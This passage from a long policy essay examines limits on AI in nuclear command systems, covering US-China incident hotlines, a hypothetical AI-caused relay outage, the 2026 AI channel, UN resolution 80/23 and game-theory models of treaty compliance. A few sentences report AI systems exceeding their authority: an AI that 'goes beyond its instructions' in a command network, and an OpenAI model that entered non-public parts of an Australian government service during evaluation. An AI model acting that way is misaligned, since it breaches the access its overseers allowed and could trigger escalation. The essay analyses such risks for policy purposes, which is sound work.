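But a promise can change what a government buys even if its rivals do not believe it. A defence ministry might order a warning system that will remain in service for 30 years. If the government has promised human control, the contract will probably include a screen that shows an officer the original sensor data. Removing the screen later to save 20 seconds would cost money and need someone's signature, and an officer who objected could cite the promise. The promise would also affect how instructors train crews and what the crews think is normal. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* makes the related argument that modest measures adopted now can establish the practices a later treaty would rest on.

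The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows that a ban can last without inspections. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit but includes no means of checking that they comply. Vaynman and Volpe found in declassified records that American officials accepted this because they thought their own intelligence would detect a Soviet weapon in orbit. Nobody has shown that any country broke the ban, although American officials have accused Russia since 2024 of developing a weapon that would violate it. An AI treaty would be harder to verify because no government could be confident that its own intelligence would detect forbidden software.

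The sceptic's argument is therefore weakest for rules that governments have little wish to break. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. If that is right, a ban on machine launch would require little transparency by Coe and Vaynman's standard, and a promise backed by physical links and occasional visits might be enough.

The argument is much stronger for warning and advice, where AI might save a leader minutes and a breach could stay hidden for years. If a rival promises to keep neural networks out of attack assessment, a government should treat the promise as a description of the rival's present plans. It should adopt the same rule only if it would want to follow it even if its rival did not.

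## How notifications and incident hotlines would work

A government can tell its rival when one of its AI systems has gone wrong, without giving anyone access to its computers. If the message arrives in time, the rival may not mistake an accident for an attack. *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026) urges the American and Chinese governments to prepare for such notifications. Melanie Sisson, an American researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, wrote it with Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

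AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an emergency in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and Washington or Beijing has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. The system might have malfunctioned or gone beyond its instructions, or an intruder might have taken it over. Jiang also worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

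Both researchers want rules on the use of AI as well as messages between the two governments. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

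### An accident in a command network

Suppose a Chinese military unit uses an AI program to hunt for intruders on its computer network. The program traces one to a foreign server and disables the server, which nobody in the unit knows also relays data from American missile-warning satellites. American officers suddenly stop receiving the data from part of the Pacific. An attacker would want to blind those satellites before firing, so the officers cannot dismiss the loss as a fault.

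The two governments might have hours to decide how to respond to the loss of a relay. The president would have only ten minutes if another sensor then reported missiles, or if the officers thought the rest of the network was about to fail.

The Americans would probably notice the problem first, so the first message might be a question to Beijing. A duty officer there would have to find the unit responsible, and the unit would have to read its program's records. The American office that received the reply would then have to pass it to the warning centre and the president's advisers. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch reached the Russian foreign ministry but went no further.

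In Jiang's proposal, a government could use a hotline to report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The receiver would need more detail than that, but each detail could put the sender at a disadvantage.

| Part of the message | What the receiver could do with it | What the sender might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the event and computers affected | Compare it with its own records | How much it can see of the receiver's network |
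| Accidental, unauthorised or under investigation | Decide whether to wait | A fault in its own forces |
| Network addresses the program used | Block the program | A tool it hoped to use again |
| Steps taken to stop the program, and when it should stop | Watch whether it stops | How well it controls its own software |
| Time of the next message | Know when to start worrying about silence | Very little |

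By asking the question, the Americans would also reveal to China that the loss of one server could blind part of the American warning system. Some officials might prefer to say nothing and raise the alert level.

### How the receiver could test a message

An attacker would also say that its attack was an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A promise about what will happen next is more useful because the receiver can check whether it is kept.

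In an example with invented numbers, American officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20% when the relay fails. China then reports an accident and promises that the interference will stop within five minutes. If it was an accident, the unit has an 80% chance of keeping this promise. An attacker would stop in time only 10% of the time, because stopping would spoil the attack. If the interference stops in time, the chance that it was deliberate falls to about 3%. If it continues, the chance rises to about 53%.

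A missed deadline would therefore leave the Americans more frightened than before the message. A sender who isn't sure it can stop the program should say so, and promise only to send another message at a fixed time.

The receiver could also look for preparations that a real attack would require, such as missile submarines leaving port. It could ask for the network addresses in the table, which an attacker would be reluctant to give because they would help the victim block the attack. These checks help most when they don't depend on the damaged network.

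### Where the exchange could fail

A country sending a notification may not know what happened. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, because opaque and autonomous systems make a malfunction harder to tell from an attack. The country that owns the system may be just as confused. If a third party had secretly taken it over, the owner might honestly deny any involvement and be wrong.

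A government may also learn of an accident late because a company caused it. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that individual records were accessed. If a model did something similar to a Chinese military network, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company noticed and reported it.

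The message might also be a lie. A country about to attack could report an accident to gain a few minutes, and one testing its rival's defences could call each intrusion a malfunction. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) raises a similar worry about satellites. Lasers and jammers can disable a satellite temporarily without revealing who used them, which makes them suitable for "probing attacks" in a crisis. A hotline would let the prober claim that such an attack was an accident, though the claim would become less believable after the second or third time.

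For this reason, a reassuring message should persuade the receiver to wait but not to lower its defences. Even waiting is risky for a country that expects to lose most of its missiles in a first strike.

Red lines could discourage honest reports. If both governments had promised that no AI would attack nuclear command systems by itself, a government that reported the relay accident would be admitting it had broken the promise. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing that an accident reported promptly would not count as a violation.

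Finally, the hotline itself may stop working. Jiang suggests new hotlines for extreme situations, such as a nuclear strike or a cyberattack that has cut power and communications. His example is CATALINK, a system that the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology is developing to keep working in a crisis.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not change US controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

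Within a week, both governments had announced an agreement. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI is its official term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese wording, which is the same except that it refers to AI. The two sides also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

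Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more communication on AI safety risks, but the article does not mention the channel. As of early December there was no public evidence that the channel was working or that anyone had used it.

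The missing definition matters for the relay example. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's "SI models", which may mean large commercial systems. A military program that hunts intruders might not count. Jiang had asked for a dedicated military hotline, which would clearly cover such a program. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those channels might be a better way to report an accident in a nuclear network.

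Staffing is just as important. Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share responsibility for AI. If an American economic official receives the alert, somebody will have to get it to US Strategic Command within minutes.

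Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared understanding of which incidents deserve a notice or how to respond. They could start with a narrow rule that requires each government to report immediately any AI system that may have entered the other's nuclear command, warning or crisis communication networks. Less dangerous incidents could wait for the next meeting. A broad rule would produce many trivial notices, and recipients might stop paying attention.

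### Confidence-building, not arms control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan thinks it more useful to judge the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them.

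She is right about the channel. It was never meant to limit either arsenal, so it should be judged on whether officials would use it in an emergency and whether the other side would believe them. Governments could also agree to it quickly because its aims are modest. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which a telephone line does not threaten.

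Some of the experts' other ideas are forms of arms control. Jiang would like the two countries to stop deploying uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait, as a first step towards a worldwide ban. Limiting forces in this way would raise all the problems of checking compliance. Jiang concedes that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances", but thinks doing nothing would make both countries more afraid.

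### Calls that China did not answer

Critics doubt that China would use a new hotline, because it has refused calls on an existing one. In February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined. China's defence ministry later complained that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

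Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such refusals to the way the Chinese government works, with junior officers having little freedom to act and nobody wanting to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that this "may take days if not longer". Political disputes can also end talks held outside a crisis. China did not follow up on nuclear arms control talks held in November 2023, and blamed American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

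But China does accept some calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Li took the call, which Milley told the Senate in 2021 was meant to reassure him. Li only had to listen, whereas a Chinese minister who took the balloon call would have had to answer for something embarrassing.

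Freeman's objection is therefore strongest when China has caused the accident. In the relay example, Beijing would have to admit a fault within minutes, and her account suggests it would say nothing. When the accident is American, a Chinese duty officer only has to receive the message and pass it to superiors, though China's leaders might still take hours to reply.

One remedy is to agree on a few messages in advance and let duty officers send them without seeking approval. An officer could reply, "We have received your question and are investigating," without admitting anything, and the Americans would at least know that someone was looking into it. China's leaders would have to approve the wording and delegate the authority in peacetime, and it is unknown whether they would.

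In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Joint exercises could help form one. Staff on both sides could send each other unannounced reports of invented incidents and time the replies. If the first approved reply took nine hours, both governments would learn that they could not rely on the line for a warning that left ten minutes to act.

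Jiang also wants agreed procedures for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment and objects in space, perhaps modelled on the international rules for investigating air accidents. Under those rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered and built it can send representatives. The purpose is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. An investigation would be too slow to stop an imminent war, but it could prevent months of suspicion after a drone crash.

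### Explaining systems before anything goes wrong

The experts at the unofficial talks found early on that they were using the same words for different things, which kept them from understanding each other's views precisely (Brookings, 2025). The two teams therefore built a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. It has two sets of definitions, one written by American experts and the other by Chinese experts (Brookings, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). Readers can see where the meanings differ, and neither side has to adopt the other's definitions.

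An agreement also needs shared definitions. Jiang wants one for "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different amount of machine autonomy. Su and colleagues think the lack of shared definitions is holding back common standards. An incident hotline would have the same problem, since a word like "unauthorised" could mean either that no officer gave the order or that the national leader did not.

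Governments could also agree on which accidents are worst. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao supports Sisson's proposal for a ranked list of risks as a starting point for talks, and suggests that the two countries recognise each other's red lines. The list could also help duty officers decide whether to wake someone.

Briefings on doctrine would let officials explain how they expect AI to change a nuclear war. Jiang mentions experts who believe AI favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first will win. If planners in either country believed this, their rival would want to know, though the information would not be reassuring. Some Chinese experts believe instead that a promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes command systems simpler and relieves the time pressure on leaders.

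Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near future. He advises deepening the existing agreement on human control before attempting detailed military talks. But he also suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks in each. Officials could do this with an invented command system, as in the relay example here, and reveal little about their own.

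Notice of major system changes would be harder to arrange. A government might announce that its warning centre would switch to new software on a given date, so that a rival who noticed unusual signals or extra staff would not suspect preparations for war. New software may also have faults that testing missed, and a rival who knew the date might be more willing to believe that an odd alert was a software error. But an enemy could also use the date to time an attack. Governments might therefore prefer to announce only the month, or to report the change afterwards.

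Bessent expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those subjects. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told reporters that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though distrust could prevent even that. Jiang's list goes further into military systems, including backups that keep a single failure from disabling everything and switches that shut a program down. A Chinese unit that had learned to test its shutdown switch could stop the program in the relay example sooner and promise a deadline with more confidence.

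## What the nuclear powers have agreed and refused so far

No nuclear-armed state has accepted a binding international rule on AI in its nuclear forces. Four of the P5 have publicly promised to keep people in control of some part of nuclear decision-making. Yet in December 2025 none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command, partly because the resolution asked for more than any of them had promised.

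### The promises of 2022 to 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The US Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise that October. Britain's defence AI strategy, published in June 2022, added that political control of British nuclear weapons would remain human however the country used AI in its strategic systems. These are statements of national policy, and a later government can drop them without breaking any law.

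In February 2023, the United States published a draft Political Declaration on the military use of AI that asked all states to keep human control over the same "critical" actions. The final version, launched that November, left out the sentence on nuclear weapons, possibly because most of the countries the United States hoped to recruit have none. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, which isn't legally binding, but Russia and China have not.

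The sentence reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, the closing document of a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI (part of the REAIM series). About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France. China attended but did not endorse it, and Russia did not attend. The Blueprint isn't binding either. The organisers postponed the third summit, as SIPRI notes in its 2026 yearbook, and when it was held in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse the outcome.

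China made its promise outside these meetings. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva the same month. In Lima on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The Lima statement covers only the final decision and not the information behind it, so it promises less than the Western wording. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement. It also had no mechanism for carrying it out. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

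### What American law requires

The United States has also put a version of the principle into law. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use such weapons requires "positive human actions".

This provision concerns what happens after the president has decided. Software that turned a presidential order into a launch with no crew involved would contradict it, but software that persuaded the president to give the order would not. Congress wrote the provision as a statement of policy, with no penalty and no definition of AI.

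A stricter 2023 bill, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, would have barred federal spending on any system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. A spending ban would have been harder to evade than a policy statement, because officials may not spend money on a purpose Congress has forbidden, and auditors can trace spending.

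### The General Assembly vote

Mexico began consulting other countries on a UN resolution in July 2025. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October, stressing that it would create no new process and cost nothing (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

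The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The full text is in UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly:

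- demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI;
- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
- puts the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

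The resolution has no legal force, despite the word "demands", but it covers far more than a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes satellites, radios and software that reroutes a message when a link fails. Read strictly, the resolution could call for human oversight of all of it, which is more than any of the P5 had promised.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the other reasons the governments gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. They are right that it mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, even though software that cross-checks sensors might prevent a false alarm. But this is a weak reason to vote no, since nothing in the resolution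 forbids such software. China gave similar reasons but only abstained.

Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution dealt only with nuclear command, leaving out other nuclear dangers from AI, and that it ignored differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose. The first objection has merit, because the resolution would not cover AI used to find missile launchers.

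RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The votes of France and Britain are hard to explain otherwise, since both voted against a text that quoted with approval their own promise on human control.

The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. It had supported a similar text in 2024. France and Britain did not vote against the resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In an explanation of its vote on military AI, the United States said it welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". It held talks with China the following year,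 which fits that preference.

### Where the nine states stand

| State | Resolution 80/23 | Public position on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | 2022 promise; 2024 statement with China; 2024 defence act |
| Britain | Against | 2022 promise; political control stays human |
| France | Against | 2022 promise |
| China | Abstained | 2024 statement, on the decision to use nuclear weapons |
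| Russia | Against | Doctrine leaves the decision to the president |
| India | Abstained | Doctrine leaves the decision to civilian political leaders |
| Pakistan | Abstained | A command authority under the prime minister controls the weapons |
| Israel | Against | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | 2022 law provides for automatic retaliation in one case |

It is no longer clear how much of the 2022 promise the United States accepts. Resolution 80/23 attributes the wording about "informing and executing" decisions only to France and Britain. The omission of the United States may have been an accident of drafting, and no public document shows that Washington has withdrawn from the promise. But the US armed forces have become more enthusiastic about AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning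 "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse large amounts of data. Analysing data is part of informing a decision, so whether the promise still holds depends on what people do with the results.

China is more cautious about military AI than its abstention might suggest. In a 2021 paper on the subject, which Lonergan cites, the Chinese government warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global balance. But scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, call a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and want the two countries to look for red lines both can accept. They do not speak for the government, though their argument about benefits resembles the one China gave for abstaining.

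Russia is the only P5 state without a statement on human control that the General Assembly could cite. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The doctrine also lists circumstances in which Russia might use them, including when it receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian territory. It does not explain how officers establish that the information is reliable, so a machine-learning model could make that assessment without violating the doctrine.

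A North Korean law passed in September 2022 requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The law does not mention computers, and "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. Either way, the aim is to convince an enemy that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. North Korea would weaken this threat by promising that a person will always decide in the moment.

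Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise anything about how it controls them. A treaty among all nine nuclear powers would need wording that Israel could accept without admitting it has these weapons, perhaps a rule addressed to "any state" instead of a list of them.

India and Pakistan have said little about AI in their own forces. India did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint, and no American-Chinese understanding applies to either country. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack, while Pakistan makes no such promise because it wants to deter India's larger conventional forces. In May 2025 the two fought for several days, and India struck deep inside Pakistan from the air. Missiles between them would arrive in minutes, so even under a rule requiring human control, their leaders would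 have very little time to exercise it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

By the time Xi came to Washington in September, he and Trump were describing the problem differently. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", a sign that he still opposed new restrictions. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Both remarks are in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

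Their governments' accounts of the meeting agree on the dialogue and the incident channel described earlier. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council said it would take place "in November 2026". According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

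A larger difference concerns human control. The Chinese readout, which Lonergan quotes, said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. The AI passage in the White House fact sheet has no such sentence. The Chinese sentence is about AI in general, so it adds nothing to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Two months later, this time an American official announced an agreement on human control. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit there. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,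 Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a third version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions differ in scope. "Any" military decision would include a warship's defences choosing which incoming missile to shoot at. Some systems already do this by themselves because a crew would be too slow. "Major" operations would leave that out. Launching a nuclear weapon is plainly a major operation, but raising the alert level or sending missile trucks out of their garages may not be, and either could frighten a rival.

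Bessent's wording covers conventional war as well, but it is weaker than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi spoke of human *control*. It requires only that a person be *involved*, which an officer who approves whatever appears on a screen would be. There is no published text to settle the matter. A week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

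The Shenzhen agreement still matters. Trump's government has reversed much of Biden's AI policy and had let the Geneva talks lapse, but if Bessent's account is accurate, American presidents from both parties have now agreed with Xi that some military decisions must involve a person. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect this agreement, a separation Washington has not usually made.

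It is unclear whether officials met separately for the dialogue promised for November. Yonhap took the September announcement to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept to their timetable, but the presidents also had to cover trade and other disputes at that meeting. By early December, neither government had published an agenda or record of a meeting of specialists on military AI.

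### The disputes behind the refusals

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed that the P5 negotiate a treaty to that effect. Beijing sees this as the natural place to begin, since a country that will only retaliate has less need to act on a warning of attack. The United States has repeatedly refused. Its allies in Europe and Asia rely on the possibility of an American nuclear response to an overwhelming conventional attack, and American officials add that nobody could verify the promise. The second objection also applies to the promise of human control that Washington has asked China and Russia to make.

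American planning is also moving further from no first use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a conventional war between great powers. Chinese officials will probably read that as allowing the United States to use nuclear weapons first.

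Disputes over Taiwan interrupt talks between China and the United States more than they prevent the two from making promises. China suspended arms-control talks over American arms sales to the island, but Xi agreed to the Lima statement only four months later. Leaders can agree on a sentence for a readout in one meeting, but officials need years of meetings to define "human control" or compare safeguards, and the next arms sale may stop those meetings.

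China's smaller arsenal makes it wary of openness, and American missile defences make it warier. In a hypothetical case, if 10% of China's roughly 600 warheads survived an American first strike and defences stopped 40 of those 60, 20 would get through. With 1,500 warheads, 150 would survive and 110 would get through. A defence that Russia could overwhelm might therefore leave China doubting its ability to retaliate.

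Trump announced the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025, and China and Russia condemned it in a joint statement that May. The United States presents it as protection for Americans. AI will probably help run it, so China might want limits on software that makes the shield faster. The United States would probably refuse, since missile defence leaves people the least time to act.

China has not explained why it is building so many warheads, and Perry World House lists American worries about that build-up among the main reasons efforts to extend New START failed. Building more warheads is one obvious response to Golden Dome, though China's expansion began well before Trump announced the system. Each government can therefore cite the other's programme as its reason for refusing limits.

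These disputes don't logically prevent a ban on machines that launch nuclear weapons. China could sign one without counting its warheads, and the United States could sign without giving up first use. The disputes matter more for detailed exchanges about warning systems, where officials would have to discuss how quickly their country plans to fire and what it fears.

### The remaining forums

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given that October on behalf of the three Western nuclear powers, calls the NPT "the foundation" for nuclear disarmament and sets the success of the treaty's 2026 review conference as an aim. The conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. It works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and without one, anything the drafts proposed on AI has no standing. Even an agreed document would have had limited reach,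 because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Talks among the P5 would answer Russia's complaint that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject first. In January 2022 the five leaders jointly stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement did not mention AI, and they have published no joint promise on human control since. The Arms Control Association reported in 2026 that China, Russia and the United States were to discuss reducing nuclear risks, so those three at least have a way to talk. Four of the five have already accepted that a person should decide on nuclear use, so only Russia would have to agree for all five to issue a joint sentence on that point. If the sentence also covered "informing" the decision, China would have to go beyond what it accepted in Lima.

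Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which is specific to nuclear weapons. The G20 includes the P5 and India, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, but it is mainly an economic forum and its declarations do not bind its members. Burnham would also have to explain why Britain voted against the General Assembly's demand for human control of nuclear weapons, the one field where Britain has already promised such control.

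## What would keep rivals inside a treaty

If the nuclear powers agreed to limit AI in their nuclear forces, no court could force them to comply. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments accept its jurisdiction, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a penalty there. A government would comply because it wanted to anyway, or because it expected cheating to do it more harm than good.

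Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection alone does not deter a government, which must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

### What cheating has to cost

A game with invented numbers shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. The two governments play it every year, unlike the trust game described earlier, so they can respond to what happened before. If both comply, each gets 4 points a year. A government that secretly cheats gets 5 that year. If its rival finds out, both breach the treaty from then on and get 2 points a year each.

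Cheating therefore gains 1 now and risks losing 2 in every later year. Suppose each year counts 90% as much to a government as the year before. The future loss is then worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) today. The series in brackets adds up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 9, so the total loss is 18. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average loss from cheating is 18*p*, which is more than the gain of 1 if *p* is above 1 in 18, or about 6% a year.

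If each year counts half as much as the one before, the series adds up to 1 and the loss is worth only 2, so the chance of detection must be at least 50%.

A secure leader who expects to face the same rival for decades may be close to the 90% case, while one who fears a coup or a war within the year may be below 50%. If next year counts less than a third as much as this one, even certain detection will not deter cheating, because the total future loss is worth less than the 1 gained today. This is a serious weakness in a crisis, because a leader who expects missiles within days has little reason to protect the benefits a treaty would bring next year.

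### After a breach

The game assumes that the victim of a violation will respond. Iklé doubted this in a 1961 article, which Brad Roberts discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). The victim might not want to upset its other plans, and people around the world soon forget a violation. Iklé also thought that merely restoring the military situation that would have existed without the treaty was a weak deterrent, because the cheat could reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even." He preferred a punitive response, in which the victim would spend more on its forces than it had before the treaty.

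In the game, however, restoring the old situation is enough to deter cheating, because each government gets 4 with the treaty and only 2 without it. Iklé's objection applies to a government that gains little from the treaty. If the cheating government would get 3.5 without the treaty, the chance of detection must be about 22% instead of 6%.

A state that responds to a violation in kind could also hurt itself. If Washington found that Beijing had put a neural network in charge of assessing attacks, doing the same might make an American false alarm more likely, so a threat to do it would not be very believable. The United States could instead withhold data or spend more on hiding its own forces.

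The United States responded to Russia's 2023 suspension of New START in this limited way. In March it stopped its twice-yearly data exchange to encourage Russia to return to compliance (Fortune, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that the United States described its further steps in June as reversible, kept to the limits on warheads and launchers, and still gave notice of missile launches under a separate agreement. Russia did not return to compliance and verification was not restored, but the response gave Russia no new reason to abandon the limits.

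A limited response is also safer when an accusation may be wrong. If two governments each had a 5% chance a year of facing a false accusation, and any accusation ended the treaty for good, the treaty would have only a 36% chance of lasting ten years. A five-year suspension would do less damage after a mistake. Under that penalty, a government that did cheat would lose about 7.4 in the 90% case, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 14% a year to deter cheating.

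### When one breach could be decisive

The calculation changes if a government that cheats successfully no longer has to fear a response. Suppose that one year of undetected cheating lets a government dominate its rival and get 6 a year permanently. If the rival detects the breach in that first year, both still fall back to 2 a year.

| How much each year counts compared with the one before | Detection needed for an ordinary breach | Detection needed for a decisive breach |
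|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 53% |
| 70% | 21% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Patience helps much less in the last column, because a patient government also cares more about the years in which it would dominate. If winning requires large losses at the start, patience can even make cheating more attractive. A government might have to lose 10 now to gain 2 in every later year. Those gains are worth only 2 today if each year counts 50% as much as the one before, but 18 if it counts 90% as much.

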